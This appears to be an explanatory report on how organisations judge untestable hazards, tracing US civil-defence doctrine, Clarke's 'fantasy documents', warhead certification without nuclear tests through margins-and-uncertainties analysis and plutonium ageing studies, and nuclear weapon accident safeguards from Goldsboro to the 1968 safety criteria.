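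Peterson nevertheless kept evacuation as his policy. Under one of his agency's plans, evacuees would dig trenches beside the highways and cover them with tarpaper. The agency also spent $12.8 million on state "survival plans" that still assumed evacuation. The House Committee later concluded that this money had gone mainly to the salaries and running costs of state and local civil-defence offices.

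In March 1955 a committee appointed by New York City's mayor estimated that trains, subways and ferries could carry a million people out of the worst danger zones in an hour. Another four million would have to leave by road, but in the likely congestion the 200 outgoing lanes could take only about one million. The remaining three million, or 37% of the city, would have no way out except on foot. The committee could discover this without a war, by counting people and traffic lanes, and it published the result although it was bad for the evacuation plan.

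Policy changed after Representative Chet Holifield held hearings in 1956 on the neglect of shelters. That December the FCDA reversed itself and proposed a national shelter system, which Blanchard prices at $32 billion. Eisenhower referred the proposal to a committee. In May 1958, more than four years after the Bravo test, a new administrator, Leo Hoegh, announced a much cheaper policy. The government would recommend shelters against fallout only, and householders, states and local authorities would pay for them. Later that year the FCDA merged with the office that planned wartime production to form the Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization.

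Few people built shelters. In March 1960 Congress heard that the 35 states and 66 cities that had reported had 1,565 home fallout shelters between them, according to *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* (Roberts, 2014). The federal government had promised to lead by example, but Congress repeatedly refused $2 million to put shelters in existing federal buildings.

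### Five agencies and seven doctrines

President Kennedy moved most civil defence work to the Department of Defense in 1961. He kept the fallout shelter doctrine but had the government find, mark and stock shelters in existing buildings, aiming for about 50 million spaces by the end of 1962. He described civil defence as insurance against an irrational or accidental attack. The comparison was persuasive but loose, because insurers set prices using records of past claims, and there were no records of a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states.

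Interest in civil defence faded later in the decade. Defence policy came to rest on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if each can destroy the other, which left little reason to spend money on protecting the population. President Nixon's administration officially adopted "dual use", which combined planning for attack with planning for natural disasters, and requested less money for civil defence than any previous administration. Under President Ford, planners turned to crisis relocation, which meant evacuating cities before an attack. Short warning had been a problem for earlier plans, and this one avoided it by assuming that tension would rise for several days first.

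The dates of the agencies in the table come from Yoshpe (1981), in *Our Missing Shield*, another history written for FEMA.

| Agency | Doctrine | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Civil Defense Administration, 1950–58 | Public shelters, then surveyed basements; evacuation from 1954 | Soviet atomic bomb and Korean War; then the hydrogen bomb and a new president |
| Office of Civil and Defense Mobilization, 1958–61 | Fallout shelters at private or local expense | Fallout, hearings in Congress, the cost of public shelters |
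| Office of Civil Defense, 1961–72 (under the Army from 1964) | Fallout shelters in existing buildings, marked and stocked by the government | A new president and the failure of the private programme |
| Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, 1972–79 | Dual use, then crisis relocation | Small budgets; later, worry about Soviet civil defence |
| FEMA, from 1979 | All hazards | A merger of scattered emergency programmes under President Carter |

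By one reasonable count, US civil defence doctrine changed seven times: to surveyed basements in 1951, evacuation in 1954, private fallout shelters in 1958, public ones in 1961, and then dual use, crisis relocation and all hazards in the 1970s. Only the changes of 1954 and 1958 clearly followed new evidence that the existing plan would fail in an attack. Caldwell had practical reasons for dropping deep shelters in 1951, but he was also speaking to the committee that controlled his budget. Kennedy had evidence that few people had built shelters, rather than evidence about how well shelters would work. The three changes of the 1970s seem to have had more to do with money, Soviet programmes and administrative order.

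In 1954 and 1958 the evidence came from weapons tests. Governments could measure the effects of a hydrogen bomb by exploding one, but they could not test how a city would respond to an attack. Planners could therefore find out that a plan was bad without having a comparable way to confirm that its replacement was good.

Blanchard attributes the course of civil defence to international crises, the quality of its leaders, money from Congress, the interest of presidents, and defence policy. He considers the main obstacles social and political, not technical. That view fits the 1960s and 1970s better than the 1950s, when he says fast-changing weapons forced frequent changes of policy. He also claims that every government study found that civil defence could save tens of millions of lives. Those studies could only calculate how many lives would be saved, and the results depended on assumptions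 about warning, targets and public behaviour.

Yoshpe complains that the federal organisation was unstable and that planners were slow to discard outdated ideas. Both can be true, because the government could move an office from one department to another by presidential order. But to replace the doctrine, it had to admit that the old one would not work and pay for a new one.

### Operation Alert, 15 June 1955

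In the mid-1950s the FCDA tried to rehearse for an attack by holding national exercises called Operation Alert. The 1955 exercise was the first in which the government left Washington and the planners allowed for fallout. Officials wrote a script of imaginary hydrogen and atomic bombs, beginning with one on New Bedford, Massachusetts, at 1:22 in the afternoon. The script also had a bomb of five megatons, equal to five million tons of TNT, hitting New York.

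*Mock Atomic Attack To Test U.S. Cities* (1955), a press report from the week before the exercise, says that 15,000 officials and employees were to leave the capital for hiding places 30 to 300 miles away. It gives the number of target cities as 49 on the mainland and six elsewhere. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Civil Defense, 1955* gives 55 on the mainland and six elsewhere, so it may have counted the six twice. Thirteen cities had no notice that they would be targets. People in the target areas had to take cover for about 15 minutes, and according to PBS, New York State had made refusal punishable by a fine of up to $500 and a year in jail. The police arrested more than two dozen pacifists who sat down outside City Hall instead of taking cover.

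The results varied widely. Most New Yorkers went indoors, but the all-clear sounded four minutes early and brought them back into the street. In Philadelphia, one of the cities given no notice, most drivers and pedestrians kept moving. Denver sent about 2,400 people to the mountains, and Houston cleared 275 blocks of its centre. In Atlanta, Honolulu and Los Angeles, government workers headed for shelter while most other people ignored the sirens. The civil-defence director in Peoria, Illinois, refused to take part because he would not ask his volunteers to give up a day's work. Reporters at the emergency press centre read about the attacks on the news wires hours before officials announced them.

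The FCDA estimated that the attack would have killed five million people, injured almost five million and made ten million homeless. These figures came from the planners' assumptions about bombs and populations, so they did not measure how well the country had defended itself. The evacuation trial was small and easy. No large city moved a substantial part of its population. Eisenhower left the White House just after noon, over three hours before a bomb was due to hit Washington at about 3:25, and several senior officials also left early. Congress stayed at work in the Capitol because it had nowhere to go.

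Operation Alert revealed faults that officials could correct. The White House's *[Defense] Emergency Action Papers* (1956) records that the exercise had shown the need to prepare certain documents for the president in advance, and sets out how agencies should prepare them. But the participants had no agreed way to interpret the results on larger questions. Eisenhower declared mock martial law during the exercise, and observers later disagreed about whether this meant civil defence had collapsed.

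A deputy director of civil defence in Washington refused to join the evacuation exercise, saying it was not a "drill but a show", and his superiors fired him. The *New York Times* thought the exercise was worthwhile because it showed how terrible a nuclear war would be. By that standard, officials could call it a success even if the evacuation plan was hopeless.

### Clarke's fantasy documents

The sociologist Lee Clarke has tried to explain why organisations keep producing plans like these. He was studying plans for nuclear war when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, and he went there to study the response. He found in the public library at Valdez that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. *Mission Improbable* (Clarke, 1999) compares plans for recovering from nuclear war, evacuating the area around a damaged reactor and cleaning up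 large oil spills. Clarke calls the worst of them fantasy documents, meaning plans that promise more than anyone can deliver.

His argument starts with an organisation that has to plan for something it has never dealt with. A company that wants to run a reactor or ship oil cannot tell a regulator that it has no idea what to do in a disaster. Guillén (2001) explains in a review of the book that such organisations must plan even when almost everyone involved can see that the task is nearly impossible.

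Planners who have no experience of a disaster draw on experience of an event that they claim is similar. Electricity companies know how to restore power after storms, and they based their plans for reactor accidents on plans that had worked in natural disasters. But repair crews usually turn up after a storm, whereas drivers and nurses in a radiation emergency might reasonably decide to look after their own families first. Clarke thinks civil-defence planners made the same mistake when they treated nuclear war as a larger version of a flood or fire.

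The borrowed experience lets planners write with apparent expertise, filling in quantities, timetables and lines of command until a vague fear looks like a risk that somebody has measured and accepted. The US Postal Service had a plan for nuclear war that set the order in which officials would replace dead colleagues and listed the available transport. When a congressional committee examined it in the early 1980s, members asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills. The plan may have been a competent guide to running a post office, but it would have been useless if there was no post to deliver.

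Clarke concludes that such a plan mainly serves to reassure people outside the organisation. He thinks it results from disputes among regulators, courts, local governments, consultants, journalists and protesters, who all make demands, rather than from a few powerful managers trying to deceive outsiders. Many of the people who write and approve the plan may believe in it.

The oil industry's plan for Alaska is a numerical example of this borrowing. The industry claimed it could deal with a spill of 200,000 barrels, or 8.4 million gallons. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, written during the 2010 BP spill, Clarke quotes the industry's account of what would happen to 4,000 barrels. About 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimming boats would collect 1,000, and another 1,000 would disperse. The remaining 1,600 would reach the shore, where workers would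 recover all but 100.

On those figures, the industry expected to recover 2,500 of the 4,000 barrels, or over 62%. Clarke sets the standard for success at 20% and says that no response to an open-water spill had ever met it. He says the planners took assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them almost unchanged to a big spill. He suspected that BP had done something similar in the Gulf of Mexico by assuming that shallow-water methods would work in deep water, though he admitted that he did not yet have the details.

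The harm a fantasy document does is less clear. Guillén notes that Clarke sometimes treats these plans as having no effect on how an organisation works, and elsewhere argues that they make it less watchful and less willing to learn. Guillén suspects the second view is right but wanted better support for it. The Alaskan case provides some support, because officials there approved the industry's plan without demanding realistic tests of the equipment and then had less reason to ask for them.

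### Lessons learned

Thomas Birkland, who studies how disasters change public policy, doubts that a disaster usually ends this problem, even though it gives planners the experience they lacked. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he argues that the reports governments write after a disaster are often fantasy documents too. Their writers need to prove that someone in authority has done something, and they can do that without finding the real causes. It is also hard to test whether anyone has learned anything until the next disaster, by which time most people have forgotten the report.

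Birkland offers a general theory of why this often happens, which allows for exceptions. The presidential papers that followed Operation Alert are probably an exception, because anyone with access could check whether the agencies had written them. A recommendation to improve coordination is much harder to check.

### What a flood can test

Clarke acknowledges that planning can be useful, and he describes disasters that good plans made less severe. Roberts goes further and defends American civil defence itself. He accepts that its shelters and evacuations would have done little in a nuclear war, but argues that its offices, volunteers and supplies were useful for other purposes. By 1955, 39 states allowed their civil-defence programmes to deal with natural disasters as well. The $12.8 million that the federal government spent on doubtful survival plans may therefore have done some good, if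 it kept people employed who later helped in floods.

When Hurricane Betsy struck Louisiana in 1965, civil-defence officials ran shelters for tens of thousands of people. In St. Bernard Parish, next to New Orleans, flooding drove 30,000 of the 40,000 residents from their homes, and the local agency sheltered evacuees in schools and gymnasiums. In Los Angeles, civil-defence command posts led the response to a fire that destroyed hundreds of homes.

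Roberts measures the success of civil defence partly by how widely states and cities adopted it and how long its offices lasted. This is weak evidence, because an organisation can last for decades without being effective. Some civil defence work was also openly meant to persuade. One regional director reminded local officials that workshops on building shelters "will not impart knowledge in depth" but would help to win support for the programme.

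Portland, Oregon, provides better evidence because civil defence visibly failed there. The city had practised evacuations and mock air raids, and in 1956 it became the first in the country to build a second command centre outside its limits. In October 1962 a storm killed forty people, and the warnings and communications proved inadequate. The city council voted to close the whole programme, which had eleven full-time jobs. The police and fire services took over the command centre and evacuation routes and used them to prepare for ordinary emergencies.

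An all-hazards agency uses the same staff, warning systems and shelters for every kind of emergency. The main argument for it is that storms and floods happen often enough to restore the ordinary cycle of failure, investigation and repair. The failure of the phones in New Orleans two hours after Hurricane Betsy began exposed a weakness more clearly than an imagined attack could have, and the Secretary of Commerce called for communications with more backup.

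However, an all-hazards agency also relies on the comparison between floods and wars that Clarke criticised. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, argued that a city unready for Hurricane Betsy could not be ready for a nuclear attack. He was probably right, but a city that copes with a hurricane might not cope with a bomb. After a hurricane, help arrives from places that the storm missed. In a nuclear war, those places might have been bombed too, and rescuers would have to stay out of the fallout.

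An agency that gets better at handling floods may stop preparing for war. *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* argues that the United States ended its civil-defence and industrial mobilisation programmes so abruptly that it would have to rebuild them almost from nothing. FEMA became easier to test partly because it gave less attention to war, the hazard it could not test. The same happened to the Army when it gave up the Pentomic division.

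### A checklist for plans

The four questions below are this report's own, based on the cases above. They are meant to distinguish a working plan from a fantasy document before a disaster happens.

1. **Could someone prove the assumptions false now?** New York's committee did so for evacuation by counting traffic lanes. Nobody could have done the same for a plan that merely promised an orderly departure.
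2. **Do the resources exist?** The shelter plan of 1958 depended on shelters that householders and local authorities had not built, and it contained no schedule by which anyone could measure progress.
3. **Has anyone tried the parts at something like full scale?** Moving 2,400 people out of Denver by arrangement reveals little about moving the whole city in a panic. Louisiana's shelters, by contrast, had held tens of thousands of people in a real emergency.
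4. **Can someone outside the organisation reject the plan?** Portland's council could and did. The regulators in Alaska had the chance but approved the oil industry's figures. Congress's own bunker, hidden under a hotel in West Virginia, escaped outside criticism until the *Washington Post* revealed it in 1992. Some of the newspaper's sources said that the members could never have reached it in time.

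## Certifying nuclear warheads without exploding them

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in Nevada in September 1992, but its weapons laboratories still have to judge every year whether the country's warheads would work. They started with the records of more than a thousand full tests, an advantage the civil-defence planners never had. However, a warhead that was in service in 1992 is now at least 34 years old, and its designers cannot explode one like it to see how ageing has affected it.

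The danger that the laboratories try to rule out is a hidden defect that runs through every warhead of one type, so that the country has fewer working weapons than its leaders and its enemies believe. (The opposite danger, an accidental explosion in a fire or a crash, calls for other safeguards, which the next section describes.)

In a hydrogen bomb, chemical explosives squeeze the pit, a sphere or shell of plutonium, until a chain reaction starts. This first stage, the primary, supplies the energy that compresses a second stage, which releases most of the energy in large bombs. According to FAS's *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*, the second stage fails completely if the primary produces too little energy. So a primary might weaken for decades with little visible effect, then drop below the minimum energy needed and leave the warhead nearly useless. The laboratories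 need to know how far each warhead's primary exceeds that minimum.

### From the stockpile to the directors' letters

The work begins with surveillance, in which technicians withdraw a few warheads of each type from the stockpile each year, take them apart and look for changes. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, listed the usual problems in *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006). High explosives and other organic materials age, uranium and plutonium corrode, and inspectors sometimes find defects. Surveillance can find only faults that already exist in the sampled warheads, and it often cannot show whether a fault matters.

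To find that out, the laboratories experiment on parts and materials. They measure the strength and density of old and new plutonium, and they fire chemical explosives around mock pits made of other metals. In subcritical experiments they use real plutonium, but in amounts or arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. The United States has run these experiments since it stopped testing (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*).

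Computer models then combine the results into a prediction for the whole warhead. To check a model, designers run it on a device that was exploded in a test decades ago and compare its output with the measurements taken then. Reactor engineers also had to reason from the parts to the whole, but they had no stock of deliberate meltdowns to check their predictions against.

The next safeguard is peer review. Los Alamos and Livermore both design the nuclear parts of warheads, while Sandia engineers most of the non-nuclear parts. Los Alamos and Livermore have competed since the 1950s, so each has the skill and motive to find mistakes in the other's work. Their rivalry is a good safeguard against carelessness, but it may be less effective against errors they share. Designers at both laboratories learned from much the same archive of explosions, and Knight and Leveson's 27 separately written programs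 failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. The government therefore also consults JASON, a group of independent scientists.

Finally, the directors of the three laboratories each write to the Secretary of Energy. According to the National Academies, they must assess whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and say whether they think the country needs to resume nuclear tests in the following year to be sure of it. If a fault required a test, the president and Congress would hear immediately, without waiting for the letters, according to a Defense Department handbook quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*.

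Three named people must answer a direct question in the letters every year. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports a certification every year since 1996, most recently on 22 September 2025. The warheads may have been certified each year because they are sound, or because the letter has become a routine that no director would want to disrupt. The evidence behind the letters matters so much partly because the record alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

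Surveillance and the rivalry between laboratories are older than the moratorium, but the larger programme of experiments and modelling, and the yearly assessment, needed new money and organisation. The Department of Energy set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program in the 1990s to provide both. The GAO, Congress's audit office, credits the NNSA with developing the programme, but the programme had been running for several years when the NNSA opened in 2000. Congress had created the NNSA as a partly separate agency within the department, largely because of security failures at the laboratories. The test ban was therefore a stronger reason for creating the programme than for creating the agency that now runs it.

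### Margins and uncertainties

By 2001 the laboratories had a great deal of evidence but no common way to express how much confidence it justified. That year they began using quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which the NNSA later endorsed as its principal method for certifying warheads without tests.

Engineers pick a quantity that must stay above a failure point for the warhead to work, such as the energy from the primary. The margin, M, is the expected value minus the failure point. The uncertainty, U, combines all the errors the engineers think they may have made in the measured properties of the materials, the computer model, and the failure point itself. They divide M by U. At a ratio of 1, the known uncertainties could use up the whole margin, so confidence requires a ratio well above 1.

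The numbers in the following example are invented. A warhead fails if its primary delivers less than 5 units of energy, and the engineers expect 8, so M = 3. They put the uncertainty from material properties at 0.9 and the uncertainty from the model at 1.2. If the two errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root:

U = √(0.9² + 1.2²) = 1.5

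M/U is therefore 2. Suppose that ageing reduces the primary's output by 0.03 units a year. After 60 years the expected output is 6.2, M has fallen to 1.2, and M/U is 0.8. The engineers' best estimate is still that the warhead would work, but they can no longer vouch for it. The organisation must either replace the ageing part, which restores M, or pay for experiments to reduce U. If neither works, it has to withdraw the warhead or ask for a nuclear test.

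| Invented case | Expected output | M | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New warhead | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| After 60 years | 6.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| After 60 years, if research has halved U | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| New warhead, if the engineers overlooked an uncertainty of 2.6 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

In the third row, nobody has altered the warhead, but the ratio has doubled because the engineers know more. The ratio falls to 1 after 50 years with U at 1.5, and after 75 years with U at 0.75. What people call a warhead's lifetime therefore depends partly on the state of research. Research can also shorten that lifetime by revealing an effect that lowers M or raises U.

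The ratio is easy to misread as a probability. If U stands for one standard deviation of a bell-shaped error, a ratio of 2 means a 2.3% chance that the output is below the failure point. If U stands for two standard deviations, the same ratio means a chance of about one in 30,000. Both figures assume that the bell shape holds far from the centre, where there is the least data. If the two errors in the example had a common cause and always pushed the same way, the engineers should have added them directly, which gives a U of 2.1 and a ratio of 1.4.

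### What the National Academies found

JASON reviewed the method in 2004, while the laboratories were still developing it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, followed with a broader study, *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (National Research Council, 2009). The study examined how the three laboratories used the method, how the method entered into the annual assessment, and whether it could help certify a proposed new warhead without resuming testing.

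The committee called QMU a "sound and valuable framework" for judging confidence in the stockpile. It found that the method helped the laboratories organise their tools and decide where to spend money, and wanted them to use it more. The method appeals to managers because they can see that a warhead with a ratio of 1.5 needs attention sooner than one with a ratio of 5.

The National Academies found that the laboratories had worked hard on uncertainty but still needed better ways to identify uncertainties, add them up and carry them through a calculation. The laboratories' list of "performance gates", the points in the explosion that a warhead must pass for the next stage to work, was incomplete, and so were the margins at those gates. The method also relied on expert judgement.

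The committee found that the figures in the 2007 assessment made the basis for the laboratories' confidence easier to see and brought out differences between warhead types. But the laboratories had explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed to be the most important. A warhead that has to pass several gates fails if it misses any of them, so a comfortable ratio at one gate does not show that the warhead will pass the others. The laboratories also disagreed about parts of the method, and the assessment discussed those disagreements. This is probably a good sign, since readers could see where the two expert groups differed instead of receiving a single number.

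### How long plutonium lasts

Plutonium aging is the best public test of certifying warheads without exploding them, because the laboratories have had to revise their assessment of it several times. Each radioactive decay in a pit's plutonium slightly damages the surrounding metal. Designers worried that the damage would build up until the primary no longer produced enough energy.

The NNSA estimated early on that pits would last at least 45 to 60 years. It had extrapolated this from observations of 42-year-old pits, according to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2006), and used it to argue for a new pit factory. An agency spokesman said that without one the country might one day find that half its stockpile had gone to waste.

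Later in 2006 the laboratories finished five years of classified studies of the pits in each warhead type. They concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years. JASON reviewed the work and found credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years for most types of primary. For the others, it found clear remedies that the laboratories had proposed or already begun. The evidence came from laboratory experiments, computer simulations and the archive of underground explosions.

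In 2012 Livermore's magazine ran an article about plutonium at 150 years, and the Los Alamos Study Group (2012), which campaigns on pit policy, publicised it. No plutonium is that old, since chemists first made it in the 1940s. The laboratories had combined theory with studies of naturally and artificially aged samples. The published figures had therefore roughly doubled in about six years, mostly because of better knowledge of the metal.

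According to JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), tests before 2010 had shown no loss of any property relevant to performance, partly because plutonium repairs some of its own radiation damage. After 2010, scientists began to see some effects, both in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in artificially aged samples. The NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021. Halfway through the plan, JASON concludes that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far do not raise doubts about current performance. It expects new assessments of margins and uncertainties for each weapon system and pit age by fiscal year 2030.

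JASON also wants the NNSA to finish Scorpius, an accelerator that will take X-ray images of subcritical plutonium experiments, but construction is late. JASON would like experiments with the new equipment before fiscal 2030 and insists on 2035 at the latest. Until then, the laboratories have to reduce U without the instrument that would probably help most.

Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, points out that these findings may weaken the case for making new pits in a hurry. Congress requires the NNSA to be able to produce 80 a year. The agency estimates that one of the two factories it needs will cost about $25 billion, a figure it calls a placeholder, and expects to complete it between late 2031 and mid-2035. It had justified its plans partly with a two-page assessment from 2019, in which JASON urged the country to restore production "expeditiously". That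 assessment was only a first phase, because the full question was too large for one summer's work.

JASON still advises the NNSA to establish the ability to make pits, in case ageing turns out worse than expected. This advice is consistent with its reassuring finding because a factory takes a decade or more to build. A government that waited for the ratio to fall before starting one would have old warheads and no replacements for years.

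### What the ratio leaves out

U includes only the uncertainties that someone thought of, a weakness that also worried Weinberg in reactor studies. In the last row of the table, the engineers missed an error of 2.6 units. They would have reported a ratio of 2 when the true one was 1, and their calculation would not have revealed the mistake. Only peer review and surveillance are likely to catch such an omission, because a rival may think of something new or a dismantled warhead may contain something nobody predicted. The ageing effects that appeared after 2010 are a mild example. They turned out to be small, but the assessors in 2006 had no observations of them to include in U.

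The models depend on the archive, and a thousand explosions is a small sample for this purpose, though a large one by the standards of untestable hazards. The explosions involved many different designs and were usually meant to develop new weapons, not to study how old ones decay. JASON warns that statistical analysis of historical data not collected for the purpose is "multivariate, difficult, and risky", and asks for outside review before anyone relies on it for major decisions. Designers have also adjusted their models to fit the same records they use to check them, so some of the agreement between them is built in. Designers can run a fairer check by holding back some old tests and trying to predict them, but even those tests involved devices younger than the warheads now in service.

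The archive is most useful for a warhead that stays close to a design the laboratories once exploded. Each refurbishment replaces some parts, and small changes can add up over several decades. A new design differs more from the start. The Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposal the National Research Council considered, was supposed to have larger margins (M). But a new pit design would have lacked an explosive test, so the laboratories would have had to rely more on judgement to estimate U. Work on it stopped in 2008, before anyone had to decide whether the larger margins justified the greater reliance on judgement.

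These objections limit what the laboratories can claim, but they don't make the method a fantasy document. Outsiders have examined the assumptions and published criticisms, technicians compare the predictions with real warheads every year, and plutonium changes slowly enough to leave time to correct errors. AI developers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) are assessing systems that change much faster.

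### US testing policy since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 (29 October in Washington), President Trump raised the possibility of resuming explosive nuclear testing. On his way to meet the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he posted that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, according to the Hoover Institution. His meaning was unclear. Russia had just announced trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, according to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026), so he might have been thinking of delivery systems rather than warheads. The NNSA, which is part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for explosive nuclear testing, not the Department of War.

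Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests would be "system tests" with "non-critical explosions" (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*). Such tests would have changed little, but in February 2026 the State Department interpreted the order differently. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a speech in which Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno said that the president had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese nuclear tests. Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw then said that the United States would match those tests. He ruled out a return to the huge atmospheric explosions of the 1950s and gave no date.

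Outside experts have not confirmed the main accusation against China. Yeaw pointed to a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 on 22 June 2020, which he thought was an explosion muffled by a large underground cavity. The head of the international test-ban organisation said that its monitors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that they can only detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. China called the allegations "outright lies". On 30 September 2026 the NNSA (2026) set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions.

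DiNanno told the Senate in March 2026 that the administration had "made no decision specifically" on what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out full-scale underground explosions. In August Yeaw defended preparations to resume explosive testing. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association still described resumption as a threat in a 9 October speech, which the association published as *The CTBT at 30* (2026). As of October 2026, the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, and its government has neither ended the moratorium nor promised to keep it.

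US law allows the president to authorise a nuclear test under certain conditions. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. Since 1993 the government has aimed to be able to carry out a test within 24 to 36 months of the president's decision. If a laboratory director reported that only a test could resolve a doubt about a warhead, the laboratory might therefore have to wait two or three years for one.

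No laboratory director is known to have asked for a nuclear test. Officials who want to resume testing mainly cite what Russia and China may be doing, not doubts about American warheads. In March the officer in charge of US nuclear forces said he saw no need for warhead tests, according to Air Force Times' *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*. Jill Hruby, who has run both Sandia and the NNSA, says that very small nuclear tests would provide some additional information but that stockpile stewardship does not need them.

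Even full-scale tests would give limited assurance, since ten successful explosions of one warhead type would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Designers would learn more from the detailed measurements, which they could use to correct their models, and they would learn a great deal from a failure. But the United States has conducted more than half of all nuclear explosions, and the experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected that if it resumed testing, its rivals would do the same and use the tests to catch up.

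## Safeguards that do not depend on foreseeing the accident

The weapons laboratories must also make sure that no warhead explodes in an accident. They cannot stage every possible accident, because nobody can list them all. In 2008 a maintenance crew entered a missile silo at an air base in Wyoming to check a faulty sensor and discovered that there had been a fire five days earlier. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver lists the contributing factors as a power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, stale air, a flammable shotgun case full of ammunition, and a lot of duct tape. The warhead was undamaged, but it is hard to imagine a designer thinking to test one against that combination.

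Engineers can instead decide which events must never happen and which functions must never stop, then design safeguards that do not depend on the cause of the accident. For example, stray energy must never reach a warhead's detonators, and water must keep cooling a reactor's fuel. Weapon designers and reactor operators both moved towards this approach after accidents exposed gaps in their lists of foreseen hazards.

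### Always and never

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never "in any other environment or for any other reason". These requirements conflict because every switch that prevents an accidental explosion can also fail and prevent an authorised one. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia asked for missile warheads to have an extra switch that responded only to the conditions of flight. The Army objected that the switch would make the warheads less reliable.

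Early atomic bombs had a simpler safeguard. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, so a crash without the capsule in place could detonate the chemical explosives but not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s designers began sealing the material inside the weapon at the factory. This spared crews a risky job in mid-air and made missile warheads practical, since nobody can insert a capsule into a warhead in flight, but it left safety in an accident dependent on switches and sensors.

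### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One of them might have exploded with 260 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013).

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses Sandia documents and an internal Sandia film to reconstruct what happened inside that bomb. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that the crew would normally have pulled from the cockpit. The bomb then fell free, which switched on its internal power. Pressure switches operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. One last switch, which the crew controlled and had left on "safe", blocked the signal.

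Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, wrote in 1969 that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed to protect it. In a sense they had worked as designed, because they checked that the bomb was falling from an aircraft, and it was. The designers had assumed this would happen only in an attack.

The fourth mechanism was not very trustworthy either. An ordinary 28-volt signal from the aircraft operated it, and a loose wire could supply 28 volts. Crew members could also move the control by bumping it, or by playing with it when they were bored. According to Sandia's film, such switches had operated by accident some thirty times.

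The sources disagree about whether the second bomb's chemical explosives detonated on impact. Wellerstein quotes a 1987 Sandia review according to which they did. Weaver writes that there was no explosion, as does another Sandia engineer, Wolfgang, in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012). All agree that neither bomb produced a nuclear explosion.

### Palomares and Thule

Wolfgang gives more weight to a less famous accident in December 1964, in which a bomber burned on an icy runway in Indiana. Its five weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a sequence their designers had not anticipated. He argues that the accident showed the need to build in safety systematically, instead of designing each weapon for a set of expected conditions.

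In the 1960s Strategic Air Command kept bombers armed with nuclear weapons in the air around the clock in case of a surprise attack. In January 1966 one of them collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares in Spain. The bomber carried four weapons. When two of them hit the ground, their chemical explosives went off and scattered radioactive material. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation, and took until April to recover a third weapon from the sea. In January 1968 another bomber crashed near Thule in Greenland. Fire destroyed its four weapons, and clean-up crews removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The airborne patrols ended the day after the crash.

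The accidents at Palomares and Thule tested a different safeguard from the one tested at Goldsboro. An implosion bomb needs its explosives to go off at many points at the same moment. A crash or a fire will usually set them off at one point, which squeezes the plutonium unevenly. A weapon is "one-point safe" if detonation at one point has less than a one in a million chance of producing a nuclear explosion. The two conventional explosions at Palomares happened without a nuclear one, which is consistent with that standard, but two cases are far too few to confirm it.

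One-point safety would not have helped at Goldsboro. As Wellerstein explains, the danger there was a genuine firing signal, which would have set off the explosives as designed. One-point safety also does not keep plutonium from scattering. Preventing that requires explosives that are harder to set off and a fire-resistant casing for the plutonium.

### The criteria of 1968

In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits on the chance that a weapon would produce an accidental nuclear explosion before receiving its first arming signal. The chance could be no more than one in a billion over each weapon's life in normal storage and use, and no more than one in a million for each weapon exposed to an accident. These limits applied alongside the one-point rule. Wolfgang's version of them counts any nuclear yield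 above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

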